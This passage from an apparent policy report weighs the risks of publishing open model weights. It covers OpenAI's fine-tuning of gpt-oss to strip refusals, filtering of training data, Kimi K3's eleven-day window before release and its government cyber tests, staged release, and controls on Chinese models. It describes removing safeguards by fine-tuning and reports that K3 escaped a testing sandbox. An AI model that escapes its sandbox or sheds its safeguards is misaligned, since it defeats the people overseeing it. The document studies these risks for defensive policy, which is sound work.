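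| Correcting mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below the experts | Below o3, clearly above the open models |

The model was good at answering questions in writing and worse at working out why an experiment had failed. On the second test, it scored one point above o3 in the paper but below o3 in the model card. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss, and the card's are for the released one. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. The retrained model did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

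Extra training made much less difference to hacking ability. In professional-level "capture the flag" contests, where players break into a system to find hidden text, the retrained model scored three points below o3. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated computer networks without help.

Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. The browser hardly helped either, because the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures happened because the model ran out of time, mishandled its tools, or gave up on an approach that was working, and had little to do with hacking itself.

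OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model didn't reach High in either field, and the company released gpt-oss. The model card gives a plain "no" to the question of whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The paper is more careful, acknowledging that gpt-oss may add a small amount of new biological capability. The last row of the table supports this, since gpt-oss clearly beat every open rival on a test whose material nobody could have found online. But those rivals had no browser and no extra training, so the comparison probably understates what they could do.

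### What the outside reviewers objected to

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to criticise the method before it ran the final tests. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22, and in its own table it lists eight of those 17 as carried out (METR, 2025).

METR's main complaint was that OpenAI wouldn't say where "High" begins. The older model o3 had already beaten the experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except the one on published laboratory procedures, so a model's rating seemed to depend heavily on that test. OpenAI replied that it had set its biology thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. It described the final decision as a "holistic process".

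This matters because the case for release relied on a comparison with o3. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't see how far o3 was below the High threshold. That margin may have been small. By the time gpt-oss came out, OpenAI was already treating another of its closed models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

One recommendation was to drop the test on published procedures from the thresholds, since it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that dropping it would leave a major gap. OpenAI also added the test on unpublished procedures, and gpt-oss fell short of the experts on that test too. The conclusion therefore has more support than it did when METR first saw the draft.

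The review was also narrow. Recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its report. OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the draft paper and the published one, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

METR also did not consider misusers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result. Anyone could download that version without paying for the training. Tse and colleagues make the same point about safeguards. Once a skilled team has removed them and republished the model, ordinary users need no skill. A budget of a few million dollars therefore limits only the first misuser.

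Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that, before testing, developers describe the expected misuser's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI did more of this than most developers. But its "below High" result applies only to the misuser it described, and few people who repeat the result will mention that condition.

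OpenAI measured gpt-oss against the same definition of High that it applies to closed models. Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability, because it lacks the monitoring and account bans that catch some misuse of closed models. This seems right to the extent that OpenAI relies on those controls for models just under the threshold.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

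Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. Safe releases would then need protection that survives further training. The usual approach is to add it to a finished model, by teaching the model to refuse or to "unlearn" a subject. Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams attack even the best of these protections, they hold for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. (A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.)

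The alternative is never to teach the model the dangerous material. Someone who retrains the model then has to supply the missing knowledge, which is harder than reviving existing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt. The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data in several stages, trained language models on the rest, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and the filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training. These figures come from a later review by Casper and colleagues, which shares five authors with the study.

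Tse and colleagues cite this study and two others as evidence that filtered models resist such attacks far better than models patched after training, and do no worse on unrelated tasks. That makes filtering the most promising protection a developer can build into weights, but it has several weaknesses.

- The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents. On a larger scale, that could cost a model useful knowledge of medicine or biology.
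- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a text containing the answer, such as a scientific paper, the model could answer questions about biological threats.
- Thousands of steps may sound like a lot, but Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The real obstacle may be getting hold of suitable training material, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.
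- Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half, but the results were discouraging. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology.

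This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn from the half of the dataset that remains. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of the filtering matter, and that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic. Companies often don't disclose how much data they removed, so it is hard to say more.

Wallace and colleagues didn't try putting the missing biology back into the model, and they say that doing so could have made it more capable than their own training did. They also suggest, more reassuringly, that a misuser might gain little from it.

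The most serious weakness of filtering is probably that a model can still use information supplied to it. Most of the improvement in the biology version of gpt-oss came from removing its refusals and giving it a browser, and filtering prevents neither. A model that knows nothing about a subject may well be worse at searching for information about it, as people are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

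Filtering may also work less well in other kinds of model. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genetic sequences instead of text, left out data on dangerous pathogens. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes research in which harmful knowledge appeared to persist in such models, and common techniques could recover it.

### How long the result stays valid

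OpenAI tested gpt-oss both relative to other open models and against an absolute threshold, High capability. Over time, one comparison becomes more reassuring and the other less so.

The comparison with other open models changed before OpenAI had finished testing. At first the main open rival to gpt-oss was DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss generally ahead of it. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with gpt-oss. The claim that gpt-oss didn't significantly advance open models therefore rests largely on two rivals released during the testing. Stronger open models have come out since, so the marginal share of gpt-oss (m in the worked example) has fallen.

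The absolute part becomes less reassuring with time, because people find better ways to use the same weights. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and small training sets, and they cite other studies in which models did better at hacking when they could divide a task and delegate the parts. Since gpt-oss mostly failed through poor time management and clumsy use of tools, better software around it might fix some of those failures without changing the weights. Casper and colleagues note that light fine-tuning and longer reasoning have already raised some models well above their advertised abilities, and that researchers poorly understand this hidden capacity in open models.

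A user can also simply run the model more often. Wallace and colleagues estimated the share of hacking challenges it would solve within k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are, with 1 meaning fully independent. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes, α is lower and extra attempts help less. With a hypothetical p of 20%, reaching a 75% chance of success takes 7 attempts when α is 1 and 39 when α is 0.5.

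For the professional-level contests, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. They thought this would put off someone attacking a live system, where repeated failures attract attention, but that a well-funded group searching a copy of some software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts. As computing gets cheaper, more groups will be able to afford them.

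Nobody has established how long the result of such a test stays valid. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the test after any material change to the training data, the training methods, the model's tools or the form of release. That works while the developer makes the changes, but after publication strangers make them and have no duty to report them. The finding that gpt-oss was below High is best read as applying to the tools of August 2025, and it becomes less reliable as those tools improve.

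OpenAI could still repeat the test on the same weights, say every six months. It couldn't withdraw the model if the result was bad, but it could warn the people who would have to cope with the consequences, and it would learn how much its first estimate had missed before it published another model. Even repeated tests have a limit. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

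### Whether other developers have followed

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported testing it with malicious fine-tuning before release. The reports that accompany most such models don't cover tampering. Some developers may have run tests privately, but outsiders can't rely on results they haven't seen.

Developers have little reason to run this test voluntarily, because publishing a bad result gives critics an argument against the release. They can skip the test and still cite their model's refusal rate. The test also requires expert data, skilled staff and a lot of computing power, which smaller laboratories may not have.

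Opinion has moved somewhat in favor of such testing, even among developers. Tse and colleagues, several of whom work for Z.AI, call worst-case testing under malicious fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They also describe Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners examined the model first, then more people got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They don't mention malicious fine-tuning in their account of the release, so it is unclear whether Z.AI tested GLM-5.3 this way.

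## Kimi K3's eleven days between online access and published weights

Like Z.AI, the Chinese company Moonshot AI offered its model, Kimi K3, as a service before publishing the weights, but it set the publication date in advance. K3 went online on 16 July 2026, and its weights followed on 27 July. During those eleven days, outsiders could test the model, and Moonshot could watch how people used it and still decide not to publish the weights.

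### A date fixed in advance

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the full weights by 27 July. Moonshot was using the time to settle technical details with the companies that would host K3 and the people who maintain the software for running it. The post mentions no safety tests and no result that would delay publication. With less than two days to go, Hugging Face's public countdown page, *Upcoming release* (2026), showed 230 people waiting.

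Only Moonshot could certainly have stopped the release. The British and American testing institutes had no authority over a Chinese company. The Chinese government could presumably have stepped in, but Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai on 17 July that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation". *Kimi K3*, an article in the open-models newsletter Interconnects, treats the speech as a commitment to open release. It infers that Chinese officials follow the risks closely and would have acted if they had measured a serious one, but outsiders can't check this inference.

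The problem extends beyond China. Zhang notes that government bodies have called restricting publication one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for using it.

### What two institutes found in a week

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking skills before its weights were released. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

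They used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a full exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model | Leading US closed models |
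|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full exploits in 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the most capable |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the 76% figure and GLM-5.2's lack of full exploits. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 doesn't mean that K3 did half the work.

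K3 was well behind the best closed models but clearly ahead of any open one. From its single complete attack, the institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. They added that the simulation has no active defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers deliberately included. The sample was also very small, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

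The comparison with closed models understates the risk from K3 in one respect. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or network attacks, so a criminal who wanted help in July might have got more from K3 than from a stronger model that refused.

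The assessment was also incomplete because the way K3 was hosted limited the institutes to a selection of their tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. After the weights were public, AISI planned to run the tests it had used on earlier open models, including a set of 70 narrow hacking tasks (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Those results would come too late to affect the decision to publish.

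### What has happened since publication

Moonshot published the weights on schedule, four days after the institutes' report. Willison (2026) noted that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the files take up 1.56 terabytes. The institutes updated their assessment on 12 August, but they still call it preliminary and it covers only the same two tests. Neither seems to have published the fuller results by early November.

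On 7 August an American security company, Frontier Security, said that K3 had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing AI systems safely. Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*, attributes the sandbox to AISI, although the account of the incident comes from Frontier Security. K3 didn't try to break into any outside website. The incident is a reason to worry that K3 may misbehave without being told to, but it isn't a case of misuse.

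After three months, nobody seems to have publicly traced a crime to K3. This is only mildly reassuring because Moonshot can't see what people do with private copies, and attackers have no reason to say which model they used.

K3's successor gives a better idea of what the July tests missed. On 24 October Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more training. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and a version of the new model solved 90.5%. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data and exercises for the version it planned to publish, which scored 81.0%. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified these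 figures.

If they are roughly right, the developer raised the share of tasks the same base model could complete from a third to more than four fifths in 100 days, even while trying to limit its hacking skills. The institutes had tested the version of K3 that Moonshot finished in July, but they couldn't test what its weights might become after more training. Few people who downloaded K3 could afford training on Moonshot's scale, but some companies and governments could.

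Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. By the company's figures, which ITHome reproduces in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, K3.1 Pro meets that standard, scoring 74.7 on ExploitBench against 100 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the standard is lenient because the strongest closed models set the frontier, and their developers can refuse requests and ban accounts. An open model can stay behind them and still give criminals much more hacking ability than they had.

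The second window was hardly longer than the first. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their publication on 5 November. Moonshot's precaution this time was the change to the training data.

### GPT-2's nine months

In 2019 OpenAI deliberately released GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text, in stages. When it announced the model in February, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

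Between the stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse, and researchers at several universities studied the model. By August OpenAI had seen people discuss misusing GPT-2 but had found no direct misuse, and in November it reported no strong evidence of any. Cornell researchers found that readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, so the last stage added little. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. But OpenAI didn't fully control the delay, because two young researchers published their own copy of the full model in August, three months before OpenAI released the original.

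Each stage of GPT-2's release put weights into circulation permanently, so it never had a closed window in the sense used here. OpenAI used a weaker open model to learn about a stronger one. It could observe what people did with copies they controlled, which it couldn't have seen through a hosted service, but only as far as they discussed it in public. During K3's window, Moonshot offered the same model whose weights it later published, but controlled how everyone used it.

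Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* counts GPT-2 among the alarms about open models that have since faded. The fear was certainly exaggerated, at least for the 2019 model. But OpenAI didn't know that in February, and delaying a text generator for nine months to find out did fairly little harm.

### How much a window can detect

Suppose that people seriously misuse a hosted model, in a way its developer can detect, once every 60 days on average, and that the cases are independent of one another. The chance of seeing at least one case in a window of T days is then

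1 − e^(−T/60)

The table gives the result for several lengths, along with a more common and a rarer kind of misuse. (The rates are invented.)

| Detectable misuse, on average | 11 days | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 15 days | 52% | 86% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Once in 60 days | 17% | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| Once in 240 days | 4% | 12% | 31% | 53% |

Observers need to watch for about three times the average interval between cases of misuse to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Eleven days is long enough for misuse that happens every three or four days, such as routine scams. A serious attack that someone attempts every couple of months would probably not show up in that time.

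Eleven days without a detected case are therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe. In the earlier worked example, the model had a 5% chance of hiding a danger. If a dangerous model would produce a detectable case every 60 days on average and a safe one would produce none, eleven days without a case would lower that chance only to 4.2%, and ninety days would lower it to 1.2%.

The same example also gives a rough best length. The expected harm from publishing was 0.05 × 400, or 20, before multiplying by the marginal share m and the surviving share s. Keeping the model closed cost 3 per half-year, or about 1/60 a day. Another day is worth waiting as long as the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds that cost, which makes the best window

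T = 60 × ln(20 × m × s) days

The formula gives a window of 180 days if m × s is 1, 97 days if it is 0.25, and 42 days if it is 0.1. At 0.05 or below, the developer should publish at once. Eleven days would be the right length if m × s were about 0.06, so someone who thinks K3 added very little to what criminals could already do might defend Moonshot's schedule. The formula assumes that the eventual harm is the same whenever the weights come out, and that misuse is the only evidence the window produces.

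The second assumption is too pessimistic, because testing can reveal what a model can do much sooner than waiting for a crime. AISI and CAISI took only a week to discover that K3 could sometimes complete a network attack. A short window with good tests can therefore reveal more about a model's abilities than a long one without them. The tests still won't show how many people want to use the model that way, or whether they succeed against real defences.

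### Misuse that a service doesn't show

Misuse observed on an online service is a misleading guide to what will happen after the weights are published. Someone planning a serious attack has good reason to avoid a company that can read their requests, especially if a countdown shows when they can get a private copy. If three in four such people wait, cases that would have appeared every 60 days on average appear every 240, and the chance of seeing at least one in a 90-day window falls from 78% to 31%.

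Fine-tuning can also make private copies more dangerous than the hosted model, and monitoring a service where customers only send questions doesn't reveal that risk.

Some kinds of misuse should be more common on the online service than on downloaded copies. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, so a small-time fraudster will probably only ever use it through a host. An online-only window could therefore give a fair idea of casual misuse but miss the few well-equipped groups that matter most.

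Online access before the weights are published can reveal misuse only if the developer also monitors for it. Moonshot's launch post doesn't say whether the company monitored K3 for misuse, and the company has published no count of suspicious accounts from the eleven days. If it wasn't monitoring, a lack of recorded misuse is not evidence that none occurred.

### Choices in a deliberate window

The most detailed current proposal is *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, the American company that develops the open-weight Inkling models. Access would begin with a limited group, widen to a monitored public service, and extend to published weights only if the evidence supports it. Reaching one stage wouldn't guarantee the next.

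The plan includes a stage that K3 didn't have, in which customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. People can do more harm this way than through an ordinary service, but the developer can monitor the training, see some of what they intend to turn the model into, and withdraw access. Vetted researchers would also examine the model's inner workings. Thinking Machines argues that researchers learned how shallow trained refusals are only because they had open weights to study, and controlled access would let them find such weaknesses before the weights are published.

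Outside testers need these arrangements in place on the first day, so that a hosting setup like K3's doesn't limit which tests they can run. Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling to test for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and loss of control. It also fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, a simpler form of the worst-case test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. The company reported finding no material risk beyond that of existing open models, but this is its own summary of tests on its own product.

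The hardest part to write is the stopping rule, which sets what result would delay or cancel publication. Thinking Machines admits it hasn't settled its rule and promises a later framework with stop conditions. Without such a rule, a developer can explain away any result, especially after announcing a publication date.

A rule also has to allow for chance. Suppose a developer agrees to hold back any model that completes The Last Ones in at least two of ten attempts. K3 would have passed, with one success. But a model with a true success rate of 30% would have a 15% chance of passing by luck, with one success or none. With 40 attempts and a threshold of eight successes, that chance falls to about 6%. More attempts take more computing, but that is a small drawback when a release can't be reversed.

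The length of the gap between online access and published weights should depend on the tests and the rule. A sensible policy would set a minimum, perhaps the 30 days that the voluntary American review allows before a release, and extend it if the testers haven't finished or have found something they can't explain. Thinking Machines wants the stages to move quickly enough that what defenders learn is still relevant, which is a fair argument for a maximum too.

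Someone also has to apply the rule. A developer knows the model best but earns money or reputation from publishing it. A government can weigh the public's interests, but it may also want to protect domestic companies or punish a foreign one, and it may explain little about its decision, as the Fable 5 order showed. Interconnects calls for a rapid public effort to train evaluators, in government and elsewhere, who have no large financial stake in the answer. They could judge whether a result breaks a rule that the developer published beforehand, even in a country where no law lets them block the release. Moonshot could have ignored their judgment, but only publicly.

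### What a longer window costs

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run K3 on their own machines. If Moonshot had waited longer than eleven days to publish them, many customers would have had to keep waiting, and those with access would have had no competing host to push down the price.

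AI models also become outdated quickly. A 90-day window would have ended on 14 October, ten days before K3.1 Pro appeared. A 180-day window would have held K3's weights back until 12 January 2027, long after Moonshot's customers had moved to something better. A business that wanted to adapt K3 would then have received an outdated model. Criminals might have used K3 less for the same reason, so part of the apparent drawback of a long delay is also how it protects people.

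Defenders would also lose something. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old programs that few people look at. A window could reduce this loss if such organisations got early access, as they did with Anthropic's Mythos, but someone would have to choose them and could easily overlook a small hospital or a volunteer project.

The effect of a delay on competition depends on whether rivals wait too. The weekend after K3's launch, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, a model nearly as large. A developer that waited six months alone would lose users and attention to a competitor that didn't. Closed companies would gain most from a long delay, because strong open models force them to charge less. Interconnects argues that this pressure is good for society, since it spreads AI through the economy and leaves less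 power with a few laboratories.

Its author still wants the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear. He doubts that even an open version of Mythos would have done much damage in mid-2026, but he doesn't expect that to hold for later models. On this view, each developer need not delay its own release, because NTIA's "policymaking runway" already provides the delay. K3 fitted that pattern in July. But if an open model were the first to gain a dangerous skill, a deliberate delay before its weights were published would be the only time anyone could still stop it.

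## Controls on hosts, users and hardware for Chinese open models

After Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, no government could keep them from the public, but governments could still try to control who hosted the model, who used it and who had the hardware to run it. They had been trying such controls on Chinese models since January 2025, when DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price.

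### Apps, devices and imports

Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state employees' official devices eleven days after R1 appeared, and Australia's federal government followed within a week. These bans are fairly easy to enforce because governments own the devices. They keep official documents off a Chinese company's servers but don't affect anyone outside government.

App-store removals affect the public. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the privacy regulator objected to its handling of personal data, and it restored them in late April. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the weights stayed online. Leaving the weights online was reasonable given the complaint, because the app sends whatever people type to DeepSeek, but a copy running on a Korean company's own computers doesn't. A user worried about privacy might sensibly have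 switched from the app to the weights.

In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, proposed a much broader bill that would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Read literally, it would make downloading R1 a serious crime. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

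### Sanctions, hosts and business use

K3 led to threats of stronger measures. Over eight days in July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models, the Treasury threatened sanctions, and 77 companies and organisations signed the open letter against premature restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) interprets his warning as an argument about trade.

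Sanctions would pressure the developer but do little about its published models. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what companies may export to a listed firm. Adding Moonshot to it would make it harder for the company to get American technology, but an American who had already downloaded K3 would need nothing more from Moonshot. Treasury sanctions could go further and forbid Americans to do business with the company, which would deter hosts that want its technical support.

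A law that made hosts liable for the Chinese models they carry would probably reduce access more. Hugging Face and the big cloud companies have money to lose, so they would remove the files quickly. But some people are already preparing for such removals. AI-Radar describes Noema Atlas, a peer-to-peer network for sharing model weights without a central server. In a June thread on an Nvidia forum, *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, users discussed what to do if Hugging Face faced restrictions. One was copying models to a storage drive at home and keeping a second copy elsewhere. These are only anecdotes, but a few such copies are enough to keep a model in circulation.

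Host liability can also reduce safety. A reputable host can keep logs, screen requests and close accounts. If the law drives it out of the market, some of its customers will move to foreign hosts that do none of this.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it stops | What it leaves | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government device bans | Officials | Use on official machines | All other use | Adopted in several places, alongside limits on government purchasing |
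| App-store removals | The developer and the stores | New installations | Installed apps and the weights | South Korea's ended in April 2025 |
| Hawley's import ban | Everyone in the US | Lawful downloads from China | Copies already in the country, and people willing to break the law | Not passed |
| Sanctions | Anyone who deals with the developer | Sales, payments and support | Copies that need no support | Threatened, with no Entity List action by mid-October |
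| Host liability | Libraries and cloud companies | Easy downloads and hosted access | Foreign hosts, torrents and private copies | No general federal rule by mid-October |
| Ban on business use | Companies that obey the law | Open commercial use | Criminals and private users | No general federal ban by mid-October |

In October, US policy was a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* likewise found in August that some officials leaned against open weights without explicitly asking for a full ban.

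### What a business ban could achieve

Whether these measures are worthwhile depends on their purpose, and one purpose is to avoid depending on China. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares Chinese open models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, arguing that the developers give the weights away, sell the services around them and profit from the resulting dependence. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that by mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, and that Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face.

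A ban on business use could reduce that dependence because most companies would obey it, but it would help more with some kinds of dependence than with others. Beijing can't switch off a copy of K3 running in Ohio, so the company using it depends on China mainly for improved versions and technical help. If those stopped, the company could keep using the old model while it looked for a replacement.

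A ban could also protect data, but only where data leaves the company. A privately run copy might still contain hidden behaviour or produce insecure code, and a company can test for both, but imperfectly.

Banning businesses from using a Chinese model does almost nothing to prevent crime. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 companies and ten criminal groups use the model. A ban persuades 950 of the companies to stop, but the criminals ignore it. The number of users falls by 94% and the amount of crime doesn't change, so a government couldn't cite the fall in use as proof of greater safety.

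The ban could make crime slightly harder to fight, because defenders would lose a tool that attackers kept. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after closed models refused. Lawfare cites that case to argue that Chinese open models fill a gap left by American laboratories. It also quotes two specialists, one at OpenAI, who doubt that distillation explains K3's performance. If they are right, the trade case for a ban is also weaker than officials suggest.

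### Why export law leaves published weights alone

Export law controls the transfer of sensitive goods and knowledge to foreigners. US rules generally exempt information and software that anyone can obtain, because requiring a licence to supply a foreign buyer who could download the item for free would be pointless.

The Commerce Department followed this principle in January 2025, when it created the first US control on model weights. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule required a licence to export closed weights if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations, but did not cover open-weight models. Tech Policy Press says the practical reason for leaving them out is that nobody can contain the spread of weights after publication, and adds that the department doesn't currently enforce the rule.

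The exemption makes sense for weights that are already public but has an odd result for those that aren't. Under the 2025 rule, a developer needed a licence to send unpublished weights to one data centre abroad, but not to publish them worldwide.

Just Security points out that removing the exemption would require developers to check who was downloading their models, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse at home. The Trump administration opposed the idea in its first year. According to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested in August 2025 that the US should export open-weight models instead of restricting them.

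Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only "at the right chokepoints". For a Chinese model, the useful ones must lie outside the file itself. The law can still cover the chips that train or run a model, computing time in a data centre, any code or technical help the developer hasn't published, and what users send to China. National Law Review warns that an American company with export-control obligations can violate them by how it uses a Chinese model. For instance, an engineer who pastes restricted designs into a service hosted in China may have exported them, but using a private copy at home doesn't export them.

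### Whether anyone could carry out a ban

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. The first difficulty is deciding what to ban.

A ban on K3's exact files would be simple to write but easy to evade. Hosts can recognise a file by its hash, a short code computed from its contents, but changing a single weight changes the hash and barely affects the model. A ban that also covered modified versions would need a rule for when a model no longer counts as Chinese. Because so many new models are built on Qwen, such a ban could affect thousands of products from American, Brazilian and Japanese developers, some of whom may not know exactly where their model came from.

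Copies are also hard to find. K3 fits on one two-terabyte drive and takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. Customs officers can't search for it the way they search for weapons. Police could find a copy while investigating another crime, and the ban would then let prosecutors add a charge. That might deter some people, but not those already planning a crime that carries a much longer sentence.

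The US has banned foreign software before. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus products in the US or updating them, but customers could keep using what they had. Antivirus software soon loses much of its value without updates, so the ban on the supplier gradually affected users too. K3 needs no updates to keep working, and its users can improve it themselves.

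A ban could therefore remove a model from large companies and well-known websites, which may be enough if the aim is to reduce dependence. But no one could conclude from the ban that a particular criminal lacks the model. The ban's legal basis in the US would also be uncertain, because it is unclear whether weights count as speech (Vagle 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

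### What it takes to run Kimi K3

People can copy K3 cheaply, but running it takes much more equipment. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, or 1,560 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a widely used accelerator (a chip specialised for AI), has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eleven of them hold 1,551 gigabytes, which is just too little, so K3 needs at least twelve to store its weights. (Rounding the files down to 1.5 terabytes gives the lower figure of eleven.)

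Servers usually contain eight of these chips, so in practice the minimum is two servers. Their sixteen chips hold 2,256 gigabytes, leaving 696 gigabytes for the data a model stores about the text it is processing. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, which would serve many more people at once. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) estimates that running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

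Most people will therefore use K3 through a host or on chips rented from a cloud provider. This gives governments a chokepoint, because a host can cut off a suspicious customer and a cloud provider can ask who is renting its machines. However, several factors limit how well these controls work.

Renting is much cheaper than buying. At $3 per chip per hour, an invented but plausible price, sixteen chips cost $48 an hour, or about $8,000 a week. Moonshot's recommended 64 would cost about $32,000 a week. Those prices would stop a teenager or a small-time fraudster, but not a successful ransomware gang. The gang could also rent through a front company or in a country where providers don't vet customers. A provider of general-purpose machines doesn't normally see which model a customer runs on them.

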